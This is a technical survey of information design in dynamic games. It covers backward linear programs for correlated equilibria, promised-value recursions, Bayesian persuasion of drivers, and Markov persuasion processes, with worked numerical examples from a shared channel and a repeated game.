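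*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) presents this backward construction as the straightforward way to find a correlated equilibrium when the number of steps is finite. Each step uses a correlated equilibrium of the one-step game that includes the continuation values already chosen. Sun and Nayyar's procedure always picks the equilibrium that is best for the designer from that step on. The resulting design is feasible, meaning that the agents will follow it, but if they are farsighted, another obedient design may be better for the designer.

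### The channel for a single step

Sun and Nayyar's channel also has penalties, which played no part in the one-step example given earlier. If the two senders exceed the capacity $\xi$, each loses 0.1. A sender also loses 0.1 at any step it begins with a full buffer. The operator suffers the same penalties, and when a transmission succeeds it earns

$$\frac{u^1 + u^2}{\xi} + \alpha\,\phi(u^1, u^2), \qquad \phi(u^1, u^2) = \frac{(u^1 + u^2)^2}{2\left[(u^1)^2 + (u^2)^2\right]}.$$

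The fairness score $\phi$ is Jain's index, a standard measure of how equally users share a resource. Sun and Nayyar set it to 1 when neither user sends.

In that example, with capacity 3, buffers of two and one, and $\alpha = 4$, the operator wanted one packet from each sender, but sender 1 could send two and earn 2 instead of 1. In the linear program, the inequality for this deviation is

$$\left[g(1,0) + g(1,1)\right](1 - 2) \ge 0,$$

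which forces both probabilities to zero. The inequalities for telling either sender to stay silent eliminate the remaining pairs in the same way, apart from two packets and one. The operator must recommend that pair, and gets 4.60 instead of 4.67.

The loss of 0.07 is small because the buffers, two and one, are nearly equal. With capacity 6 and buffers of five and one, each sender would again send everything, and the operator would get 3.77 instead of the 4.33 it would get if it could hold both to one packet. Recommending privately doesn't help the operator in either case, because no recommendation to the other sender could make the extra packets collide.

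### Mixing unequal recommendations with equal ones

Collisions become possible when both buffers hold two packets and the capacity is 3. In the last step, the choice between sending one packet and sending two looks like this.

| | Sender 2 sends 1 | Sender 2 sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 sends 1 | agents 1 and 1; designer 4.67 | agents 1 and 2; designer 4.60 |
| Sender 1 sends 2 | agents 2 and 1; designer 4.60 | agents −0.1 and −0.1; designer −0.1 |

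The senders are playing a version of chicken. The operator wants both to send one packet, but a sender that knew this was the plan would send two. Let $a$ be the probability of recommending one packet each, and $b$ the probability of each unequal pair. A sender told to send one packet gains 1 by sending two if the other was also told one, and loses 1.1 if the other was told two. It obeys if

$$a(1 - 2) + b(1 + 0.1) \ge 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a \le 1.1\,b.$$

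Since $a + 2b = 1$, the operator can set $a$ no higher than 0.355, so it has to recommend unequal pairs with a combined probability of at least 0.645. Sun and Nayyar's ten-step computation gives the same answer, with the probability of unequal recommendations in this state reaching 0.64 at the end.

At the first step, the probability of unequal recommendations is only 0.02. The calculation for the step before the last shows why it is so much lower. A new packet reaches each buffer with probability 0.8 per step, and sender 1's continuation values follow from the last-step solutions. If sender 1 sends both its packets and sender 2 sends one, sender 1 will have an average of 0.8 packets for the last step, all of which will get through. If each sends one, sender 1's expected reward at the last step is 1.37. Sending a second packet when told to send one therefore raises sender 1's current reward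 by 1 but lowers its expected future reward by 0.57, for a net gain of 0.43. If sender 2 has been told to send two, the extra packet lowers sender 1's total expected reward by 1.66, because it causes a collision and leaves both buffers crowded. The inequality becomes $0.43\,a \le 1.66\,b$, and the probability of unequal recommendations falls to 0.34.

With more steps left, a packet held back now is more likely to get through eventually, so a sender gains less by sending it immediately, and a small chance of a collision is enough to deter it. Farsighted senders help the operator here, because myopic senders would apply the last-step inequality at every step, and the operator could never recommend one packet each more than about 35% of the time.

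With these odds, a sender told to send one packet has the same expected payoff whether it obeys or sends two. As in the earlier game of chicken, we assume in the calculation that it obeys.

### What obedience costs over ten steps

Sun and Nayyar ran the channel for ten steps with capacity 3, $\alpha = 4$ and every starting state equally likely. They compared the recommendations with the direct-control benchmark and with a version of direct control in which the operator must give each sender at least the expected total it earned under recommendations.

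| | Designer | Sender 1 | Sender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 44.83 | 8.01 | 8.01 |
| Direct control, agents' totals guaranteed | 43.55 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| Recommendations | 43.33 | 8.67 | 8.67 |

The order of the three rows was certain in advance, because an operator with direct control can copy what the obedient senders do, which meets the guarantee by construction. Only the sizes of the gaps are new. The operator does 1.50 worse under recommendations, or 3.4% of the benchmark, and 1.28 of this loss accompanies the senders' higher totals. Senders do better under recommendations partly because an unequal pair fills the channel with three packets, while the operator's preferred pair uses only two places.

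Sun and Nayyar call the remaining 0.22 the cost of sequential rationality. The second row is a constrained Markov decision process, a planning problem in which one controller chooses all the actions but must keep some expected total above or below a limit. The limit applies only to the expected total as calculated at the start, which can have odd effects later.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example of this by Moshe Haviv. A system must spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a branch where it spends 20% of its time in them, whatever the controller does. Otherwise, the controller chooses between earning $10 a step and earning $20 a step with 10% of the time in bad states. The $20 option satisfies the limit by itself, but it brings the average calculated from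 the start to 15%. The controller therefore has to take the $10 option because of a branch that the system has already avoided. Chong and colleagues show that the best plan from the start remains best later only if the limit is adjusted at each point the system reaches, which in Haviv's example means tightening it from 12.5% to 5%. They also warn that the limit can become unreasonably loose in states the system is unlikely to visit.

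A controller that guarantees a sender 8.67 in expectation can give it little in some states and make up for this in others. But a sender that chooses its own actions decides again in every state, so a good average gives it no reason to obey in states where it would do better by disobeying. The operator therefore has to make obeying worthwhile for the sender in every state, which in this channel lowers the operator's reward by only about 0.5%.

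That figure comes from one set of parameters, with identical senders and light penalties, so it is weak evidence about other systems. The design in the last row has a total loss of 1.50 and the senders will follow it, so the best obedient design loses at most 1.50.

### Recommending a collision

With the capacity reduced to 1, an operator with direct control would have both senders stay silent at the seventh of ten steps when each buffer holds two packets. This is partly because the fairness score gives silence the maximum score. Silence is worth 4 to the operator at that step, while one successful packet is worth only $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. When it can only recommend actions, the operator instead tells each sender to send one packet, although it knows that the packets will collide and that it will lose 0.1.

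Recommending silence fails because the senders would not obey. A sender that expects the other to be silent can send one packet, which is sure to get through. A collision looks just as hard to sustain. If the operator always recommends that both send in this state, each sender knows the other is about to send and could save 0.1 by holding back. It obeys only if its continuation value is at least 0.1 higher after a collision than after letting the other's packet through.

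The same comparison rules out taking turns. A sender that would rather collide than let the other go first will also refuse a recommendation to hold back while the other sends, except in a tie. The operator therefore has no recommendation that the senders would obey and that would get a packet through.

The operator partly caused this situation, because the senders' continuation values at step 7 depend on what the operator will recommend at steps 8 to 10. The backward procedure fixed those recommendations before accounting for their effect on obedience at step 7.

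## Using later treatment to reward earlier obedience

A designer can get farsighted agents to obey now by treating them better later. The backward procedure rules this out because it has already fixed the later steps to favour the designer.

### Giving up 6 later to gain 100 now

Sun and Nayyar's messaging paper gives an example with one agent and two steps. In the first step, the agent either helps the designer or works for itself. Helping earns the designer 100 and the agent nothing, while working for itself earns the agent 4 and the designer nothing. The state in the second step is high or low with equal probability if the agent helped, and always low if it did not. Only the designer sees the state. The agent can then gamble, in which case it gains 10 if the state is high and loses 5 if the state is low. The designer earns 20 whenever the agent gambles.

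A designer working backwards starts with the second step, where an agent that has helped gains 2.5 on average by gambling without knowing the state. The agent will therefore obey a recommendation to gamble in both states, and the designer earns 20. But helping is then worth only 2.5 to the agent, which can earn 4 by working for itself, so it refuses to help. After refusing, it knows that the state is low and won't gamble either, so the designer earns nothing.

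Sun and Nayyar compare this with a design that recommends the gamble only when the state is high. The designer's expected reward in the second step falls from 20 to 10, but the agent's continuation value rises from 2.5 to 5. That is enough to make the agent help, and the designer's total is 110.

The designer can do slightly better by being less generous. Suppose it always recommends the gamble in the high state and recommends it with probability $q$ in the low state. The agent's continuation value is then $5 - 2.5q$ and the designer's is $10 + 10q$. The agent helps if its continuation value is at least 4, so the designer can raise $q$ to 0.4.

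| Recommendation after the agent has helped | Agent's continuation value | Designer's continuation value | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble in both states | 2.5 | 20 | 0, because the agent does not help |
| Gamble only in the high state | 5 | 10 | 110 |
| Gamble in the high state, and 40% of the time in the low state | 4 | 14 | 114 |

The direct-control benchmark is 120, so the last design loses 6 and the backward procedure loses everything.

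The shared channel has the same problem on a much smaller scale, even though everybody there sees the state. With two steps left, capacity 3 and two packets in each buffer, the operator had to recommend unequal pairs with probability 0.34 under the backward procedure. This was because a sender could gain 0.43 by sending two packets when both senders were supposed to send one.

Suppose the operator changes its plan for the last step. If both buffers again hold two packets, it recommends only the two unequal pairs, each half the time. This lowers the operator's expected reward in that state by 0.02, because it never gets its favourite pair, but raises each sender's from 1.32 to 1.50. Leaving a packet in the buffer therefore becomes more attractive. The gain from disobeying at the earlier step falls to 0.32, and the operator needs to recommend unequal pairs only 28% of the time. Its total over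 the two steps rises from 9.12 to 9.14, compared with 9.33 under direct control.

### A game in which the designer needs a memory

The revised channel plan is still a Markov rule, because the operator looks only at the buffers. In other systems, the designer does better if its recommendations also depend on how the agents have behaved. In the simplest case, the state never changes. Two agents play the following game twice, and the designer wants the largest total.

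| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays L | 1 and 1 | 5 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Agent 1 plays M | 0 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Agent 1 plays R | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

If the agents played only once, neither would obey a recommendation to play M. An agent earns 1 more from L than from M when the other plays L or M, and its best reply to R is R. With only L and R left, the designer does best by recommending R to both, for a total of 6.

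Playing twice makes no difference under a Markov rule. The state is the same whatever the agents did in the first step, so the designer must treat them the same way in the second. The agents therefore play the first step as if it were the only one, and the designer's total is 12.

A designer with a memory can recommend M to both agents in the first step, then recommend R in the second step if both obeyed and L if either did not. An agent that obeys earns $4 + 3 = 7$. Its best deviation is to play L in the first step, which earns $5 + 1 = 6$. In the second step the agents obey either recommendation, because R is the best reply to R and L is the best reply to L. The agents' total is 14, and no design that the agents would obey can beat it, because the first step yields at most 8 and the second at most 6.

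The difference grows with the number of steps. Over ten steps, the designer can recommend M nine times and then R, and switch permanently to L after any disobedience. This earns the designer 78, compared with 60 under the best Markov rule and 80 under direct control.

Memory also ends the deadlock in the channel with capacity 1, where the operator recommended a collision at the seventh of ten steps. The operator could instead tell sender 1 to send a packet and sender 2 to stay silent. If both obey, sender 2 gets priority for the last three steps: it sends one packet at every step, and sender 1 sends only when sender 2's buffer is empty. If sender 2 disobeys, sender 1 gets priority instead. A sender without priority has no reason to interfere, because it would only cause a collision, so sender 2 would give up almost all its later packets by disobeying now. Sender 1 obeys too, because sending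 gets its packet through and it would gain nothing extra later by staying silent.

### Where the optimality proof breaks down

In their May 2026 paper on the channel, Sun and Nayyar state in Theorem 3 that the Markov rule from their backward procedure is optimal even among rules that use the whole history. The game above fits their model, with two agents, a single state and no hidden information. In this game, a rule with memory earns 14 and no Markov rule earns more than 12, so the theorem is false in general.

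The error is in an earlier proof that Theorem 3 relies on. Sun and Nayyar take an arbitrary obedient rule, keep its recommendations for the current step, and replace all later ones with those of their own procedure. They then assume that the agents will still obey at the current step. The replacement cannot lower the designer's continuation values, because the procedure's later choices are at least as good for the designer. But it also changes the agents' continuation values, and their obedience depends on those values. In the repeated game, the replacement makes the second recommendation R whether or not the agents obeyed. An agent that deviates then earns $5 + 3 = 8$ instead of 6, so it no longer obeys the recommendation to play M.

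This gap also undermines the weaker claim that the procedure finds the best Markov rule. The two-step channel calculation is a counterexample, because one Markov rule earns 9.14 there while the procedure's rule earns 9.12.

The first version of the messaging paper, from 2025, also claimed that backward linear programs give an optimal design. In an October 2026 revision, Sun and Nayyar added the gambling example and limited the optimality claim to myopic agents, whose obedience doesn't depend on continuation values.

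The channel operator's loss of 1.50 over ten steps, compared with direct control, may therefore be due to the procedure as well as the senders' freedom to disobey.

### Promised values

A designer whose recommendations depend on the whole history soon has too many cases to plan for. Instead of tracking the history, it can record one number for each agent, the promised value, which is the continuation value it has committed to deliver. Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava used this idea in 1987 to study long-term contracts between an employer and a worker. In 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to compute the whole set of values that players can get in equilibria of a repeated game.

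For a jointly controlled system with two agents, let $D_t(x)$ be the set of pairs of promises $(w^1, w^2)$ that the designer can deliver from step $t$ onward when the state is $x$. After the last step nothing remains to deliver, so $D_{T+1}(x)$ contains only $(0, 0)$. Working backwards, a pair belongs to $D_t(x)$ if the designer can find probabilities $g(m^1, m^2)$ for its recommendations, and a new pair of promises $v(m, x')$ from $D_{t+1}(x')$ for each pair of recommendations $m$ and each next state $x'$, that together satisfy two conditions.

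The first condition is that the designer keeps its current promise to each agent $i$:

$$w^i = \sum_{m} g(m)\left\{ r^i_t(x, m) + \mathbb{E}\left[v^i(m, x')\right] \right\}.$$

The second is obedience. Let $\underline{v}^i(x')$ be the lowest value for agent $i$ in $D_{t+1}(x')$, which is the harshest punishment available there. For every recommendation $m^i$ and every alternative action $u$,

$$\sum_{m^j} g(m^i, m^j)\left\{ r^i_t(x, m^i, m^j) + \mathbb{E}\left[v^i(m, x')\right] - r^i_t(x, u, m^j) - \mathbb{E}\left[\underline{v}^i(x')\right] \right\} \ge 0.$$

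Each expectation uses the next-state probabilities given the actions the agents actually take. This is the obedience inequality of the backward linear programs, except that the designer can now choose the continuation values from the deliverable set, whereas before they were fixed.

The designer also computes the highest payoff it can get while keeping each pair of promises. It has no earlier promises to keep at the start, so it picks the initial pair that gives it the highest payoff.

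In the gambling example, an agent that has helped can always secure a value of 2.5 by gambling blindly, and it gets at most 5 if the designer reveals the state. The designer can deliver any value $w$ from 2.5 to 5, which gives the designer a continuation value of $30 - 4w$. Under backward maximisation, the designer chooses 2.5 because its continuation value is highest there. But the agent will help only if $w$ is at least 4, so a designer that keeps track of its promises chooses 4 and earns 114 overall.

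In the last step of the repeated game, both agents earn the same amount under any obedient design, and the designer can give each of them anything from 0.75 to 3. The lower limit is less than the 1 that each earns when both play L. An agent that plays L with probability 3/4 and R otherwise earns at least 0.75 on average, whatever the other does. If both play this way, they are in equilibrium and each earns exactly 0.75 on average.

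With two steps left, the designer can also treat the agents unequally. For instance, it can recommend L to agent 1 and M to agent 2, then R to both, for total rewards of 8 and 3. Agent 2 accepts earning nothing in the first step because it would gain only 1 by switching to L, and if it did, the designer could reduce its second-step reward from 3 to 0.75.

Each time the designer replaces an old promise with a new one, it makes the kind of adjustment that Chong and colleagues found necessary for a planner that must keep an average within a limit.

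### What promises cost to compute

*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies a designer that advises a single farsighted agent. Both see the state, but at every step the designer also sees something the agent does not, which it can use in its advice. If the agent ever disobeys, the designer permanently stops advising it.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that a rule with memory can earn the designer strictly more than any Markov rule. They explain that the designer must reward an agent that passed up good opportunities earlier, but need not reward one that had none. A Markov rule must treat both agents the same way if they are now in the same state.

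Suppose we extend the gambling example so that chance first decides whether the agent's own work is worth 4 or 0, with equal odds, and both parties see the result. A designer with a memory promises the agent 4 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, and earns 114 or 120, an average of 117. A designer whose second-step advice cannot depend on what the agent gave up must promise the same amount in both cases. If it promises 4, it earns 114 in both. If it promises 2.5, the agent helps only when its own work is worth 0, and the designer earns an average of 60.

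The best Markov rule is also harder to find than the best rule with memory, even though it is much simpler to write down. Bernasconi and colleagues show that approximating it within some fixed percentage is NP-hard, even if the designer settles for approximate obedience. The problem is hard because the rule's advice in each state has to suit every route by which the agent might have arrived, so the designer cannot choose the advice for one state without considering the others.

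To compute a rule with memory, Bernasconi and colleagues use promised values. The designer starts with a promise of zero. At each step, its advice depends on the state, its private observation and the current promise $w_t$. It then sets a promise for the next step, which may depend on its recommendation and on the next state. They treat a promise as a minimum and call the designer honest if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + w_{t+1}\right] \ge w_t,$$

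where $r_t$ is the agent's reward at this step. If the designer is honest at every step, the agent really does receive at least what it was promised. Whether it obeys then depends only on its reward now, the next promise, and what it could earn without advice after disobeying. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the designer loses nothing by restricting itself to rules of this form.

A promise can be any number, so Bernasconi and colleagues round promises to a grid. If the designer falls short of its promise by up to $\eta$ at each of $H$ steps, the shortfalls add up to at most $\eta H$. A designer that wants the agent to gain no more than $\varepsilon$ by disobeying can therefore use a grid with spacing $\varepsilon / 2H$. At each grid point, the designer has to choose the probabilities of its recommendations and the next promises together, which is hard because the problem multiplies one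 by the other. They solve an easier version, in which the designer can randomise over promises, and then round the average promise down to the grid.

The total running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in the size of the problem. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the grid has 2,001 possible promises. A system with 16 states and four actions then requires solving about 320,000 small problems, whereas it has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ possible histories by the tenth step.

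The resulting rule earns the designer at least as much as the best fully obedient rule, but only if the agent passes up gains of up to $\varepsilon$. If the agent takes every small gain, the designer has to leave a margin, as the mediator did in the game of chicken.

The computation grows steeply with the number of agents. The designer has to record a promise to each of them, so two agents with the same grid give about four million pairs of promises for each state and step. Punishment is also harder to calculate. With one agent, the harshest punishment is to stop giving advice, because the agent can always ignore it. With several, the harshest punishment is the equilibrium that is worst for the agent that disobeyed, and the designer has to compute a separate one for each agent.

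A designer can also simplify the problem by remembering less. In *A Fast Algorithm for k-Memory Messaging Scheme Design in Dynamic Environments*, Fan and Shen study designers whose messages to a farsighted agent depend only on the previous $k$ steps. In the repeated game, remembering one step is enough for any number of repetitions. Agents play L while the designer is punishing them, so the designer can always tell from the last step that a punishment is under way.

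### Promises the designer would rather break

In the gambling example, the designer promised to recommend the gamble in only 40% of low states. Once the agent has helped, the designer would earn 20 instead of 14 by recommending it every time. An agent that still trusted the advice would obey and get 2.5 instead of the promised 4. But an agent that expects this will not help, so a designer that cannot commit loses all 114 that it could have earned by committing.

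In the repeated game, the designer is tempted to forgive. It has no difficulty recommending R to obedient agents, because it prefers R in the last step anyway. After a deviation, though, it is supposed to recommend L and accept a total of 2 when it could have 6. The agents would also prefer forgiveness, including the one that obeyed, which otherwise loses 2 through no fault of its own. But if the agents foresee that the designer will forgive, an agent earns $5 + 3 = 8$ by deviating, more than the 7 from obeying, and the designer's total falls back to 12.

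A punishment is easier to believe if the designer loses little by carrying it out. In the channel with capacity 3, the operator can punish a sender that caused a collision by giving the other sender the two places in the last step. The operator earns 4.60 from either unequal pair, only 0.02 less than from its best recommendation at that point. Combined with the earlier change to the last step, this punishment lets the operator cut the probability of unequal pairs to 0.24 and raises its two-step total to 9.16. A designer should therefore look first for later designs that are almost equally good for it but not for the agents. Sun and Nayyar's procedure does not use this opportunity, because it chooses among solutions that are equally good for the designer without taking into account the agents' earlier incentives.

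In some designs, the designer is never tempted to abandon its policy. *Informational Puts* (2024) describes an information policy for a designer that wants many agents to coordinate on one action. Its signals usually make the agents slightly more optimistic about the action and occasionally make them much more pessimistic. The small increases in optimism move the agents towards beliefs at which the action is best for each of them whatever the others do. Agents who foresee this expect later agents to choose the action, which makes it worth choosing now. The policy achieves the theoretical maximum for how much the agents play the designer's preferred action over time, and the designer always wants to continue with it, so it would gain nothing from being able to commit.

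### What the designer has to offer

In the repeated game and the channel, the designer sees every action. If it saw only a noisy result, it would sometimes punish an obedient agent by mistake. The same mistake might happen when the designer threatens to cut payments.

The recursion assumes that each agent knows what the designer currently owes it. An agent can work this out if it sees all past states, actions and recommendations. Otherwise it has to guess, and it finds it harder to notice when the designer breaks a promise.

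Even a designer that can commit is limited by what the agents will do. In the repeated game, it cannot credibly threaten a deviating agent with zero by telling one agent to play L and the other R, because each agent would earn more by copying the other. The harshest punishment available in the last step leaves each agent with 0.75, and the best reward is 3. The designer can therefore vary an agent's later payoff by 2.25, well above the 1 that an agent gains by refusing to play M.

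If playing L against M earned 7 instead of 5, an agent would gain 3 by switching from M to L, and the designer could no longer get both agents to play M for certain in the first of two steps. It still could in the first of three steps, because the range over the two remaining steps is twice as large, at 4.5.

Without R, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better with L whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both played M. The agents would play L in the last step regardless of what had happened before, so the designer could not use that step to reward obedience in the one before it. The same would be true of every earlier step, and the designer would earn 2 per step however long the game lasted.

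In 1985, Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna gave a general condition for games with two agents. If each agent earns more in some Nash equilibrium of the one-step game than in another, then a long enough repetition of the game has subgame perfect equilibria that come close to any feasible average payoffs above what each agent can secure for itself. The choice of equilibrium in the final steps rewards or punishes the agents for what they did earlier.

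A designer facing a single agent cannot choose between equilibria. If the agent also sees everything the designer sees, it can work out its own best plan, so no recommendation can raise or lower its continuation value. To reward obedience through later treatment, the designer must therefore know something the agent does not, or be able to pay the agent.

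## Deciding what to reveal when the designer knows more

A designer who knows something the agents do not can influence them without paying them or changing any rule, because their choices depend on what they believe. This works even with one agent and one step. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described this basic case in 2011 and called it Bayesian persuasion.

### One driver and one road

A road is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise. A driver who takes it gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and a driver who stays away gets 0. The driver therefore takes the road if the chance that it is good is at least 0.5. The designer sees the road's condition and wants the driver to take the road either way. If the designer says nothing, the driver never takes the road. If the designer always reports the condition, the driver takes it 30% of the time.

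The designer can double that figure by committing in advance to a rule that is only partly informative. It recommends the road whenever the road is good, and with probability $q$ when it is bad. By Bayes' rule, a driver who hears the recommendation believes that the road is good with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}.$$

This is at least 0.5 when $0.7q \le 0.3$, so the designer can raise $q$ to 3/7. The driver then hears the recommendation on every good occasion, which is 30% of the time, and on three sevenths of the bad ones, which is another 30%, so the driver takes the road 60% of the time.

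No rule can get the driver to take the road more than 60% of the time. The driver's belief that the road is good varies with the message, but it must average 0.3, because messages don't change how often the road is good. Suppose the driver takes the road a fraction $P$ of the time. The belief is at least 0.5 on those occasions and at least zero on the others, so its average is at least $0.5P$. Since the average is 0.3, $P$ cannot exceed 0.6.

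Half of the recommended trips are on a bad road, so following this advice gives the driver an average payoff of zero, the same as with no information. Honest reports would have given an average of 0.3.

The designer's rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium with a single agent. With more conditions and actions, the designer can find its best rule by solving a linear program, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sequential Information Design*.

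### Beliefs that carry over from one step to the next

When there are several steps, what an agent learns at one step also affects what it believes at later ones. Sun and Nayyar handle this by dividing the information at each step into a common part $c_t$, which the designer and all the agents know, and private parts, each known to only one of them. The common part determines a shared belief about the state and everybody's private information. The designer works backwards from the last step, solving one linear program for each possible $c_t$. The obedience inequalities in each program average over this shared belief.

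The method requires what Sun and Nayyar call strategy-independent beliefs, which means that once $c_t$ is known, the shared belief does not depend on the strategies that led to it. Without this assumption, the designer could not write down the program for the last step, because the belief would depend on earlier rules it has not yet chosen.

The assumption can fail in the single-road example if the driver returns the next day without having learned what condition the road was in. A driver who heard a recommendation on the first day believes the road was good that day with probability 0.5 if the designer used its best rule, and 1 if it reported honestly. The driver's belief at the start of the second day therefore depends on the rule used on the first. If everybody learns the first day's condition by the next morning, their belief about the second day depends only on that condition and how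 often conditions change, whatever the designer recommended.

The assumption concerns only beliefs, so the agents' actions can still change the state and the designer's rule can make some histories more likely than others. Sun and Nayyar give two information structures that satisfy it. In one, the designer sees the current state, and the agents learn every state, action and message one step late. In the other, the designer and the agents all see a global state, and each agent also sees a local state that depends only on the previous global state, the previous actions and chance. The designer doesn't see the local states, so it knows less than the agents.

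Sun and Nayyar prove that solving linear programs backward in time finds the best design when agents are myopic, although it can miss the best design when they are farsighted. The replacement argument that failed in the repeated game works for myopic agents because they ignore continuation values, so they still obey today if the designer changes its later recommendations. The designer still plans ahead, because each program includes the designer's value for the state that the agents' actions lead to.

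### Ten drivers and two routes

Sun and Nayyar illustrate the method with ten myopic drivers who each choose between two roads on two successive days. The safe road always has condition 1.5. The risky road has condition 1.2 on a bad day and 2.8 on a good one. A driver's reward is the condition of the chosen road minus the fraction of all drivers on it. The first day is equally likely to be good or bad, and the second day is the same as the first with probability 0.9. Only the designer sees the risky road's current condition, but everyone knows its condition on the previous day. The designer wants to maximize the drivers' total reward.

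If $k$ drivers take the risky road when its condition is $x$, their total is

$$k\left(x - \tfrac{k}{10}\right) + (10-k)\left(1.5 - \tfrac{10-k}{10}\right) = 5 + (x + 0.5)k - 0.2k^2.$$

This is highest at $k = 2.5(x + 0.5)$, which is 4.25 on a bad day and 8.25 on a good one. A designer who controlled the drivers directly would therefore send four on a bad day and eight on a good one, for totals of 8.6 and 18.6.

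Drivers who knew the condition would accept the split with four on the risky road, though one of those four could switch without losing anything. On a good day they would overcrowd the risky road. All ten would take it, for a total of 18, because even the tenth driver would earn 1.8 there and only 1.4 on the safe road. The designer needs to keep two drivers off the risky road on a good day, and it can do so only if they suspect that the day is bad.

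This works on the first day. The designer randomly picks four drivers for the risky road if the day is bad and eight if it is good, and privately tells each driver which road to take. Six drivers in ten hear "safe" on a bad day and two in ten on a good day, so a driver who hears it thinks the day is bad with probability $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$. Switching to the risky road would lose this driver 0.2 on a bad day and gain 0.6 on a good one. The expected loss, $0.75 \times 0.2$, and the expected gain, $0.25 \times 0.6$, are both 0.15, so the driver is indifferent, and we assume again that such a driver obeys. The designer then reaches the direct-control benchmark, which averages 13.6, compared with 13.3 from announcing the condition.

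| | Drivers sent to the risky road if it is bad | Drivers sent if it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 4 | 8 |
| Recommendations on day one, or after a bad day | 4 | 8 |
| Recommendations after a good day | 5 (98% of the time) or 6 | 9 (56% of the time) or 10 |
| Condition announced to everybody | 4 | 10 |

After a good day, the drivers already put the probability that the risky road is good at 0.9. Under the first day's rule, a driver who heard "safe" would still put it at 0.75 and would gain 0.4 on average by switching to the risky road. So the designer has to accept at least nine drivers on that road when it is good.

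It also sends a fifth driver to the risky road when that road is bad, which lowers that day's total by 0.1. The extra crowding means that anyone who switches to the risky road by mistake on a bad day loses 0.4 instead of 0.2. Drivers are therefore more willing to obey when they hear "safe", and the designer can keep one driver off the risky road on more of the good days. The occasional sixth driver is a by-product of the calculation, because always sending five on bad days, and nine on five ninths of the good ones, does just as well for the designer.

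With selective recommendations, the designer expects a total of 17.3 after a good day, compared with 17.6 under direct control and 17.06 if it announces the condition. Over both days, it expects 27.05 with selective recommendations, 27.2 under direct control and 26.6 if it announces the condition. Selective recommendations therefore recover three quarters of what the designer would lose over both days, relative to direct control, by telling the drivers everything.

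On the second day there are 2,048 possible histories, one for each combination of yesterday's condition and the ten drivers' choices. Only the drivers' belief matters for the calculation, and it depends only on yesterday's condition, so the designer needs just two linear programs.

### Learning the rule from a stream of agents

Wu and colleagues call their model a Markov persuasion process. One of their examples is a ride-hailing platform that knows where riders are waiting but cannot order its drivers to go there. At each step a new agent arrives, sees a public state such as the supply of drivers in each area, and receives a recommendation from the designer. The designer also sees a private outcome, such as which riders are currently active. A new outcome is drawn at random at each step. The agent acts once and leaves, but its action and the outcome both affect the next public state.

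New agents have no later steps to consider, and the fresh draw keeps their beliefs independent of earlier recommendations. A designer who knows the model can therefore find the best rule by working backwards, solving one linear program for each state and step.

Wu and colleagues then study the case where the designer knows the agents' rewards but must learn its own rewards, the odds of the outcomes, and how the state changes over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The agents do know the odds, so small errors in the designer's estimates are dangerous. In the single-road example, suppose the designer believes that the road is good with probability 0.3 when the true probability is 0.29. With $q = 3/7$, a driver who hears the recommendation thinks the road is good with probability 0.488 and stays away, so the designer's success rate falls from 60% to zero.

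A more cautious designer picks a rule that works for every probability that is plausible given its data. If the lowest plausible value is 0.28, it sets $q = 0.28/0.72$, or about 0.39. If the true probability is 0.3, the driver then takes the road 57% of the time, only three percentage points less than if the designer had known the probability. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose is similarly pessimistic about the agents' beliefs. It is optimistic about the designer's own rewards, and assumes that actions with little data have rewards at the high end of what is plausible, so that the designer tries them.

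They measure its performance by regret, which is how much more the designer would have earned by using the best rule from the first episode. With high probability, regret over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per episode roughly halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. The bound also grows with the size of the problem and is proportional to $1/(p_0 D)$. It assumes that, in every state, each action has probability at least $p_0$ of being better for the agent than every other action by at least $D$. Some assumption like this is necessary. If an action were best for the agent at only one exact belief, a designer with any doubt about the odds could not reliably get agents to take it, however long it learned.

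Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Persuasion Processes*, object that a platform rarely knows what its users want. They add that the factor $1/D$ can be exponentially large when some action is best only under a narrow range of rules. In their model, the designer starts out knowing nothing about the agents' rewards either, so it cannot avoid giving some bad advice. Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues therefore track a second quantity, the violation, which is the total that agents lose by obeying instead of taking their best action.

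If the designer later learns the reward of every available action in the situations it met, both regret and violation grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. If it learns only the rewards of the chosen actions, it must use some episodes to experiment. Regret is then of order $T^{\alpha}$ and violation of order $T^{1-\alpha/2}$, where the designer can choose any $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and violation like $T^{3/4}$. With $\alpha = 2/3$, both grow like $T^{2/3}$.

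Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on both rates at once. They compare two situations in which only one of the agent's two actions benefits the designer. The agent prefers that action in the first situation and the other action in the second. Recommending the action that benefits the designer risks harming the agent, while recommending the other risks giving up the designer's benefit needlessly.

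Their analysis assumes that agents always follow recommendations. They justify this by noting that the agents know nothing about their own rewards and that the average violation per episode goes to zero. But a low average does little for the agents who arrive early, because each appears only once and is made worse off by experiments that benefit later agents.

### Beliefs that the designer's own rule creates

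In the models so far, the designer takes the agents' initial beliefs as given. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) studies agents who do not see the state and whose actions affect the next state. An agent who knows nothing about the past can only base its initial belief on how often each state occurs in the long run, which depends on the designer's rule.

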